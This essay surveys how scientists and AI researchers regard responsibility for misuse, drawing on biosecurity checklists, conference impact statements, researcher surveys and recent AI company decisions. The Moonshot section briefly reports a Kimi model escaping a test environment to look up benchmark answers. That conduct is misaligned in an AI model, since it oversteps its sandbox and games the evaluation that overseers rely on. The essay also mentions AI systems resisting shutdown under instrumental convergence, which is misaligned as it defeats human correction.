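The Netherlands Biosecurity Office has tried to help researchers recognise misuse without waiting for a reviewer. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free web page with 15 questions for people who work with microorganisms. Eleven are about the organism, for example whether the research might make it more stable outside its host or more resistant to drugs. One is about whether others could use the resulting knowledge and technology maliciously, and the last three are about harm to the environment, the economy and society. Each question comes with published examples.

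Researchers can answer each of the scan's 15 questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Anyone who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to a biorisk adviser, a staff member who handles biological safety and security. Answering "no" to all 15 makes dual-use potential unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating the scan when plans change, when results are surprising and before publication, because officials often hear about a problem only when a paper is about to appear.

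Specific questions can reveal dangers that a general one would miss. The ninth question on the Quickscan is whether the research could affect detection methods or diagnosis. The Swiss scientist whose strains escaped a detection method saw the dual-use potential only during an interview, but would probably have answered yes to this question at once.

The web page is anonymous and stores answers only on the user's own computer. A researcher can therefore answer honestly without risking her grant, whereas the same answer on an American attestation might put it at risk. But nobody will know if she never opens the page, or if she closes it after a worrying result. Experts checked the questions for accuracy and clarity, but this did not test whether people who use the scan then act differently. A university could test that fairly easily by giving the scan to half its laboratories and counting how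 many from each half contact the biorisk adviser.

### Impact statements at a machine-learning conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The organisers were unclear about how much the statement mattered. On one page they said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another they said they might reject papers on ethical grounds. They also told researchers submitting theoretical work that they could use a stock sentence saying the work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

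Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words, and about 9 per cent had none, although every accepted paper eventually had to include one. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and many regarded the task as a burden.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements, chosen at random from 1,899 papers. Efficiency was the most common subject, appearing in 30 per cent of them. Bias came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and effects on the media, such as fake news, in 6 per cent. Some authors mentioned that malicious people could misuse their work, often in a sentence near the end. One team conceded that its method could have military uses, but added that so could any method of the same kind.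 Another thought misuse unlikely because similar technology was already available. In 27 statements, authors suggested that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical.

Seventy-two statements (24 per cent) named or implied who should address the possible harms, such as the engineers or companies that deployed the system, policymakers, or researchers. A few authors took on a task themselves, for example joining policy discussions. Another 22 statements (7 per cent) recommended precautions without saying clearly who should take them. The remaining two-thirds or so apparently did neither.

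We can't conclude from the statements that most authors felt no responsibility, because the instructions were about consequences, not about who should deal with them. A researcher who had restricted access to her model might have left this out because nobody asked. It is also hard to fit much into 100 words. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote their statements near the end of the project, partly because the conference had announced the requirement late. A statement written at that stage could hardly affect what they built.

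Nanayakkara and colleagues mention an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers, which found that authors hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. In the statements required in 2020, authors discussed a fairly wide range of both. So a rule can quickly get people to write about consequences, but this doesn't show whether they would have thought about them again once the rule was gone.

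### From statement to checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why. A checklist is easier to complete and check than a statement, but authors can also more easily fill it in without thinking.

Later versions of the checklist added a more useful question about misuse. By 2025, authors had to state whether their paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Papers submitted without the checklist did not go to reviewers. The voice-cloning student would have to say what she had done to limit access, not just that fraud was possible. The student at the next desk, whose general method makes any model cheaper to train, could reasonably answer that the question did not apply.

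Other conferences have different requirements. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required an impact statement since 2024, but gives authors a standard sentence to use if they see nothing that needs special attention. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses a checklist with a question about whether authors have discussed the potential risks of their work. All these requirements apply when a paper is ready to submit, and by then it is late to change the design of the research.

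### Making funding depend on review

Stanford University required applicants to a large grant programme for AI research to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from several disciplines, called the Ethics and Society Review, read each statement and could ask for changes. The university released the money only after this process was complete.

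In 2021, Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and their colleagues, who ran the review, published an evaluation of its first year. All of the roughly 26 researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects to the review. Fifty-eight per cent said it had influenced the design of their project, with a margin of error from 37 to 77 per cent. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often.

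These results are better than anything from NeurIPS, because changing a design is an action. However, the researchers reported the changes themselves, to the people who had controlled their funding, and there was no comparison group. A researcher may also credit a review for a change she had already planned.

The procedure makes it fairly hard for an applicant to hand responsibility to the panel. She has to describe the risks first, and the panel sends problems back to her instead of solving them. She can also ask colleagues, which partly answers the objection that computer scientists know little about crime or politics. The drawback is the labour, since several professors can discuss a few dozen proposals, but a conference with thousands of papers would need far more of them. Stanford's panel also reviewed only proposals for one source of funding, so a researcher with other funding could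 skip it.

### What colleagues do and what they approve of

Written rules compete with what researchers see around them. Psychologists distinguish *descriptive norms*, what people believe their colleagues do, from *injunctive norms*, what people believe their colleagues approve of. The two can conflict. A postdoc may believe that everyone in her laboratory approves of considering misuse but that nobody does it.

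Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren showed the influence of descriptive norms in a 1990 study of littering. They left handbills on car windscreens in a garage. When the floor was clean, 14 per cent of drivers dropped the handbill on it, compared with 32 per cent when it was covered in litter. The drivers presumably all knew that people disapprove of littering, but those in the littered garage could see that others did it anyway.

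Greene and colleagues found that most life scientists accepted some responsibility for managing risk but rarely thought about misuse. Publicising the first finding may encourage people, but publicising the second may lead the few who do think about misuse to think they are wasting their time. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more, but not when the researchers added a smiling face to show approval.

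People may also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this in 1993 among Princeton students, who were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined.

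A similar misunderstanding could keep misuse off the agenda of a laboratory meeting. Suppose that six of eight members would like to discuss it, but each will bring it up only if she thinks at least half the group agrees. Nobody has ever mentioned it, so each of the six guesses that only one or two others care. All six keep quiet, which seems to confirm their guesses. A show of hands would correct them. A new rule that puts misuse on a form might also work, because nobody would have to reveal her opinion by raising the subject.

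It isn't clear how often this happens among researchers, though the language-technology researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed showed little sign of it.

### Safety in academic, government and industrial laboratories

The type of employer seems to affect how researchers treat ordinary laboratory hazards. In a 2016 study, Imke Schröder and colleagues compared the safety attitudes and practices of researchers in universities, government and industry. Academic researchers reported wearing protective equipment less consistently than those in industry.

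Differences in safety practice between company and university labs probably have more to do with supervision than with character. A company can dismiss a chemist who refuses to wear goggles, and an accident may stop production. Professors have far more independence, and their students learn from their example. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey showing that principal investigators with high status often resist safety requirements. If so, the American government now gives the first decision about dangerous research to a group that may include some of the people least inclined to follow rules. But Gillum and colleagues also mention evidence that researchers disregard rules because they find them badly designed or impractical, in which case improving the rules would help more than making them stricter.

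The comparison with lab safety may not hold for misuse. Unlike wearing goggles, considering misuse protects strangers rather than the researcher, and nobody can see whether she has done it. Companies also have less reason to worry about harm after a sale than about a fire in their own building, so an employer that is very good at preventing accidents could still ignore what customers do with its products.

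### Learning to see weapons work as responsible

A workplace can also change what people think responsibility requires. In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, studied nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (*Nuclear Rites*, 1996). Many were churchgoers, and their politics varied a good deal, with liberals among them, although he had expected them to avoid moral questions or hold hawkish views.

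The weapons scientists Gusterson studied shared the belief that nuclear weapons prevent wars. On this view, a designer who made the weapons reliable was helping to ensure that nobody would ever use them. Some thought it would be worse to work on conventional weapons, which armies buy to kill people. New scientists usually arrived without a complete theory of deterrence. Many came for the physics, the equipment or the pay, and learned to think this way from their colleagues. Taking part in nuclear tests, which Gusterson compared to rituals, gave them experience of controlling the weapons and made them more confident that people could control them.

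Nuclear weapons designers intended to make weapons, so their work isn't a case of downstream misuse. Selection also explains part of the scientists' agreement, since people who thought the work was wrong were unlikely to apply. Still, the case shows a problem with measuring responsibility by questionnaire. These scientists could have sincerely agreed that researchers should consider the harmful uses of their work, because they had considered them and concluded that continuing was the responsible choice.

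If nuclear deterrence works, the designers were right to see their work as responsible, so their appeal to it as a higher purpose isn't necessarily moral disengagement. Gusterson also spent time with the laboratory's opponents, who feared nuclear war too but learned from their own friends and meetings that the responsible thing was to stop the work.

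## Beliefs about risk, politics and personal background

AI researchers who work under the same rules can still disagree about misuse. Suppose two colleagues of the voice-cloning student are equally worried about telephone fraud. One thinks the laboratory should restrict access to its models. The other thinks the government should make banks refund the victims, and would release everything. They would give similar answers to a survey about risk, although only the first accepts any responsibility for misuse.

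Most surveys of AI researchers measure their concern about AI's risks, but few measure whether they accept responsibility for misuse. Gender, politics, employer and knowledge of AI safety all correlate with concern to some extent, although it is much less clear that they correlate with acceptance of responsibility. In a large American survey that measured both, researchers who saw more risk in AI didn't generally accept more responsibility for how others use it.

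### Researchers in 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17 per cent of those they emailed (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Sixty-eight per cent thought AI safety should have a higher priority, and 59 per cent supported review before publication for work with some chance of doing harm. Supporting review is closer to accepting responsibility than being concerned about safety is, but under the proposal institutions would do the reviewing, so a respondent could support it and still leave misuse to the reviewers.

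Eighty-four per cent of respondents also said that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same about the trained model. So the voice-cloning student could have withheld her model in 2019 without breaking a rule that most of these researchers believed in.

Fifty-eight per cent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, while 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public. Most respondents had never faced this situation, and people tend to predict that they will behave well. An employer's decision to build weapons is also easier to recognise than downstream misuse, because the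 purpose of the weapons is clear.

### The greatest worries in 2024

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories.

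Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). About 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or do it irreversible harm. Fewer than 1 per cent named fraud, the voice-cloning student's problem, as their main worry.

The true share of respondents who worried most about deliberate misuse is probably higher than 10.6 per cent. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents who mentioned misuse rarely explained what kind they meant or who was responsible for it.

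Researchers outside that 3 per cent may still have thought catastrophe possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked 2,778 researchers for predictions instead of worries. Roughly 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent, according to a summary by the AI safety researcher Severin Field. Someone can believe this and still worry most about fake news, because fake news is already here. The two surveys measure different kinds of concern, and neither figure measures what researchers think they should do.

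Concern about AI doesn't always go with caution either. About half of the UCL respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely than disbelievers to worry most about existential risk or controlling AI (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The few who worried most about these risks may not have been the ones who wanted speed. Among all respondents, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, even though malicious use was the most common worry and an open model can't be withdrawn once it is released.

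Fewer than one in twelve invitees replied, and Tech Brew points out that they did so before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Their worries may well have changed since.

### Who should answer for the harm

The UCL survey included one statement about responsibility. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' effects in the real world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers to pass responsibility on to users.

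However, a university researcher who agrees may not count herself among the people who create AI systems. She may be thinking of large companies or their executives. The British public distinguishes companies from researchers. When YouGov asked Britons whom they would blame most if an AI system went rogue, 55 to 58 per cent in every age group chose the company, while 10 to 21 per cent chose the individual researchers or engineers. Being held responsible also suggests blame after the event rather than a duty beforehand.

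*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey's first report, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports as a main finding that researchers and the public disagree about whose job it is to make sure people use AI safely. The later paper gives the two-thirds figure only for the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether women, men, academics or company staff were more likely to agree.

### Gender and nationality

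Women in the UCL survey were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry, at 8 per cent compared with 4 per cent. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries. The usual 5 per cent significance level would be too lenient here, because with some 50 categories of worry and five ways of dividing the respondents, the team could have made about 250 comparisons, and about a dozen of those would look significant by chance alone. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, a view that expresses concern but explicitly makes the regulator responsible.

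In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 problems, from data privacy to cyberattacks. Men tended to give lower ratings across all 13. Again, the question did not ask about researchers' own responsibility.

Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI scientists in the United States. After controlling for politics, news habits and several other factors, Bao found that men and women rated AI's risks about equally, though men rated its benefits about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Older scientists saw slightly less risk.

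The best evidence that gender predicts acceptance of responsibility is still the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which women were much more likely than men to say that releasing an easily misused system is unethical. If women in AI do feel more responsible, the reason could be that they more often belong to the groups that biased systems harm, or that they work in different subfields. None of these surveys can distinguish between these explanations.

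Nationality can matter for particular risks. In 2019, researchers who took their first degree in China rated the importance of managing competition between the United States and China at 2.3 out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who studied in Europe. People probably notice the risks that would affect their own country or career, so it is hard to identify a type of researcher who is worried about risks in general.

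### Politics and faith in science

Bao's survey ran in March and April 2022 and was sent to researchers at American institutions who had published AI papers. About 8 per cent of those invited responded, and 2,199 of the 2,352 responses were suitable for analysis. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). They also rated themselves from liberal to conservative on separate five-point scales for social and economic issues.

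More conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit. Risk ratings were 0.12 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of the social scale, and 0.07 points lower for each step on the economic scale. Other things being equal, a scientist at the conservative end of both scales would therefore rate the risks about 0.8 points lower than one at the liberal end of both. That is a noticeable difference, but few respondents were very conservative. Politics and attitudes to science together accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in risk ratings.

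The choice of risks may also have produced some of this pattern. The four risks in the final scale were that AI would worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and replace workers. The four benefits were a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help in fighting terrorism. In American politics, liberals talk more about inequality, and conservatives more about national security. If the risks had included terrorists designing weapons with AI, conservatives might have appeared more worried than liberals. The list didn't include downstream misuse as such, so the survey doesn't show which side worries about it more.

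Bao also measured *deference to scientific authority*, the belief that scientists should decide what is best without much interference. AI scientists didn't answer the usual three questions about it consistently, so Bao used only one, on whether scientists know best what is good for the public. Those who agreed saw slightly less risk and slightly more benefit. Those who believed that science is the best way to understand the world also saw more benefit, but there was no clear difference in how much risk they saw.

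### Seeing risk without accepting responsibility

Bao also asked respondents how much they agreed with the statement "Scientists are responsible for the way their discoveries are used by other people." Bao sorted the respondents into five groups by the risks and benefits they saw. The last two columns show each group's average agreement, from 1 to 5, with that statement and with the claim that existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient.

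| Group | Share | Risks seen | Benefits seen | Scientists are responsible for others' use | Regulation is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | High | High | 2.73 | 2.19 |
| Supportive | 23% | Low to medium | High | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| Sceptical | 21% | High | Low to medium | 3.01 | 1.87 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | Medium | Medium | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Indifferent | 6% | Low to medium | Low to medium | 2.68 | 2.47 |

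The ambivalent and supportive groups saw similar benefits in AI, but the ambivalent group saw much more risk. Their average responsibility scores were still almost identical, at 2.73 and 2.71. The ambivalent group was clearly less likely to think regulation was sufficient. For these scientists, seeing more risk was associated with wanting governments to do more, but not with holding scientists more responsible.

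The sceptical group saw about as much risk as the ambivalent group but less benefit, and it accepted somewhat more responsibility. Perhaps people more readily excuse scientists for harm if they expect the work to do a lot of good. But the sceptics were also the most liberal group and the least inclined to think that scientists know best, so any of these differences could explain the result. Even the sceptics averaged only the midpoint of the scale, which means they were roughly evenly divided.

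These figures are simple averages, not adjusted for age, field or anything else. The size of the groups also depends on the statistical model. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the version that Bao and two colleagues published in 2025, the ambivalent group is still 41 per cent of the sample, but the sceptics fall to under 10 per cent and the ambiguous group rises to 29 per cent. The finding about the sceptics is therefore less secure than the comparison between the other two large groups.

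Schwartz's theory of norm activation starts with a person noticing what will happen if she herself does nothing, so it does not necessarily predict that people who see more risk will accept more responsibility. A scientist can expect AI to threaten liberty and see no connection with her own work on, say, tumour detection. Asking scientists whether their own research could do harm would be a fairer test of the theory.

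In the 2024 UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. But in 2022, the average AI scientist leaned slightly against holding scientists responsible for how others use their discoveries (2.79), which makes the UCL figure weaker evidence that researchers accept responsibility for misuse of their own work. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed some minds, and the UCL sample was international. But the simplest explanation is that many researchers distinguish between people who build products and people who make discoveries, and count themselves among the discoverers.

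### Knowing the safety literature

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew some ideas from AI safety. These included *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to keep checking AI systems that have become more capable than they are, and *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

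People who knew AI safety concepts better were more concerned about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

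One of the nine statements in the survey came closer to describing a professional duty: "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks." Seventy-seven per cent agreed, and agreement was almost unrelated to familiarity with the three best-known safety ideas (the correlations were −0.06, 0.06 and 0.09, none distinguishable from zero). Forty-three per cent agreed that people overstate the risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

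Even this statement is only about whether researchers should be concerned, not whether they should act. Much of the survey was about AI systems acting on their own, which is a different problem from people misusing them.

Professional safety researchers may also account for most of the link between familiarity and concern. They made up about a tenth of the sample, and most were recruited through a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the terms well and very rarely thought the risks overstated. The group averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which seems plausible, these two links alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 (0.5 multiplied by −0.4) between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated in the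 whole sample. That is close to what Field found, and it would hold even if learning the term had no effect on anyone else.

### Companies and universities

The UCL survey found only modest differences by type of employer. People in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent compared with 4 per cent) or jobs (9 per cent compared with 7 per cent) as their greatest worry, though the gap for jobs is small enough to be due to chance. Karanam reports that about 3 per cent of respondents in both universities and industry named existential risk.

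In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking about AI systems that could take over AI research and so improve themselves. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models, and four had previously worked at such companies. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more doubtful that it would lead to explosive progress.

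Company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture in which doubt earns respect. One professor said, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. "Industry" in the UCL survey included any firm whose staff had published an AI paper, while the interviews covered a handful of companies trying to build the most powerful systems. The interviewees were also unusual. Field and colleagues recruited them through papers and workshops on related subjects, professional contacts and referrals from other interviewees, and 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part.

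This too is evidence of concern rather than responsibility. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, and those who went into detail suggested rules such as compulsory reporting of progress in automating research. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Companies and governments would have to carry out all of these measures, but the interviewers had asked about governance, so the answers don't show that anyone refused a personal duty. They do show that a researcher can call a risk severe and urgent while working for a company that is creating it.

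### Which way the causation runs

Worrying about bias doesn't change a person's gender, so if one affects the other, gender must affect the worry. Political views mostly form before a career in AI begins, so they are also more likely to affect opinions about AI than the other way round. The direction is less clear for news habits. In Bao's survey, attention to political news was more strongly associated with higher risk ratings than political views were. Reading about surveillance and job losses may worry people, but people who are already worried may also read more about them.

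Knowledge of AI safety has the same problem, but Field ran a small experiment that randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned no such danger. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the news article. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. Still, if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect Russell's argument to have had more effect on people who had not seen it before.

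Researchers' views about responsibility may also affect how concerned they are about misuse. A researcher who has decided that misuse is someone else's problem has little reason to read about it, and one who badly wants to release a model has a reason to believe the danger is small. If this is common, surveys will find that unconcerned researchers accept less responsibility, but informing them about the risks may not lead them to accept more.

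Interviewees offered several explanations for why views differed by employer. Company researchers said they had seen firsthand how quickly the systems improved. They also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, which is a selection effect. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies dependent on investors benefit from exaggerating what their systems will do. Most current employees thought the path to automated research was fairly clear, but the four who had left frontier companies held mixed views. The belief may fade once people no longer hear it every day at work, or people who already doubted it may have been more likely to leave.

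## Building safety norms among AI developers

Company researchers may discuss AI's dangers more freely than academics do, but they usually have less control over what becomes public. An AI company decides when to release a model, so an engineer there can only object, while a university biologist can decide not to submit a paper. Most of the evidence on who accepts responsibility comes from university scientists, so it may not apply to the people who build the most capable AI systems.

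Proposals for AI often borrow from biology and chemistry. The three fields compare roughly as follows:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or taboo | Ban on biological weapons, without routine inspections | Ban on chemical weapons, with inspections | No comparable ban |
| Licensing | Vetting for people who handle certain microbes and toxins (United States) | Controls on certain substances | No general licence to build or release models |
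| Who controls release | Mostly the scientist and a journal | The scientist and a journal, or a company | Mostly the company |
| Size of team | Often about a dozen people | Often about a dozen people | Hundreds or more |
| Commercial pressure | Weak in basic research, strong in drug companies | Strong in industry | Very strong |

A treaty gives people an agreed example of what is wrong, but there is little sign that the biological and chemical weapons treaties made individual scientists feel responsible. Participants in Dando and Rappert's seminars almost never mentioned the biological weapons treaty, and the leaders of the chemists' international union were reluctant to get involved with the chemical weapons treaty. Weapons also have few other uses, whereas the same AI model may help millions of people repair programs and a few people break into them. Governments could ban systems built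 specifically to design nerve agents, but companies would still have to decide how much chemistry to teach a general-purpose model.

Biologists don't need a licence to practise, so the comparison with licensing can mislead. The American government vets people who want to handle particular microbes and toxins, but most biologists never need its approval. The closest equivalent in AI would be to vet employees who can copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. This might prevent theft, but it would do little to make honest engineers think about how customers use the model.

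AI differs most from other research in how much control developers can keep after release. Nobody can take back a published method or a model whose weights anyone can download. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can still restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out. Developers of hosted models therefore have a poor excuse if they say they can't control their work after release.

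A big company may be as likely as a small laboratory to contain someone who objects to a release, even if each employee feels less responsible. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom somebody apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. But if five people each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent, almost the same as for one person alone. Unlike a bystander calling an ambulance, however, an engineer usually can't stop a release alone.

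Drug companies face commercial pressure more like that on AI developers than university laboratories do, because they also compete for large profits. The law requires them to show that a product is safe before they sell it, but this mainly protects patients, not other people whom someone might deliberately harm with the product.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage as part of Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out designing weapons.

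The signatories, about 5 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company, accepted some personal responsibility for what their employer did and acted on it under their own names. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues a year later, nearly a third of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign over lethal autonomous weapons. Analysing drone footage is less extreme, and Google backed down before many people had to decide whether to resign. Still, the small number of resignations suggests that researchers overestimate how readily they would leave.

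Google's staff knew who the customer was, so this wasn't a case of downstream misuse. The company could also afford to lose one small contract. Its policy lasted only until February 2025, when Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

### Moonshot's training data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It had removed cyberattack material from the data and exercises it used for training. The company said it aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

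| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but they kept the model below DeepSeek's, which the uncut version would have beaten. On these figures, Moonshot achieved its aim. This aim relies on a version of the argument that someone else would publish the work anyway. If a rival releases a better hacking model next year, Moonshot can release an equally good one without breaking its own rule. People who download the weights may also be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

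This was a company policy, so it is weak evidence of what Moonshot's engineers felt. Outside pressure may have contributed. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, but a company could hardly filter its data and train a model like this in a week. It is more likely that earlier events influenced the policy. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

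### Doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources mostly worried that people could not control the models, which is a different problem from misuse, though both are reasons to hold a model back.

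Someone can doubt that a model is safe without accepting a duty to do something about it. The employees who talked to a reporter did act, at some risk to their jobs, but they described the decision as one for executives, who they feared would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Those are company policies, though worried employees may have helped bring them about.

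According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Both men took the risk very seriously and seem to have felt some responsibility for it, so a survey measuring concern or sense of responsibility would probably not have predicted which of them would resign.

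### Withheld cryptographic methods

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

Because two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could probably do so too. Secrecy was still useful, contrary to a crude version of the argument that someone else would publish it, because it gave defenders time to adopt newer cryptographic standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies planned to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, and every month that an attacker needs to repeat the work gives other organisations time to do the same. The announcement told attackers that there was something to find, but without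 it few defenders would have hurried.

The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so both company policy and outside influence shaped the decision. They also had a selfish reason for discretion, because the weaknesses affected their own systems. Individual researchers may well have felt responsible too, but a joint corporate statement is poor evidence of that.

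### Deadlines for six companies

The clearest case of outside pressure is an agreement between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In September 2026, the companies signed a voluntary accord that gave no dates. In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, they agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by the end of the year. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they are also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

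The agreement gives some employees official duties. At each company, those duties cover misuse only if the company counts it as part of "model safety". Anyone outside the new team could reasonably conclude that safety is now the team's job.

### Making misuse review part of a job

Any attempt to make misuse review somebody's job carries that danger, but there is good evidence that naming a person works. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. Only 4 of 20 people sitting nearby tried to stop the thief, compared with 19 of 20 when the radio's owner had first asked them to watch his things. By agreeing to the request, a particular person took on a task that would otherwise have been left to anyone nearby.

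Evidence from technology companies is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 American product managers, who coordinate the teams that build a product, and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. Seventy-seven per cent said it was hard to use AI responsibly because it was unclear what responsibility looks like. Some did nothing because they assumed other teams were handling it. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

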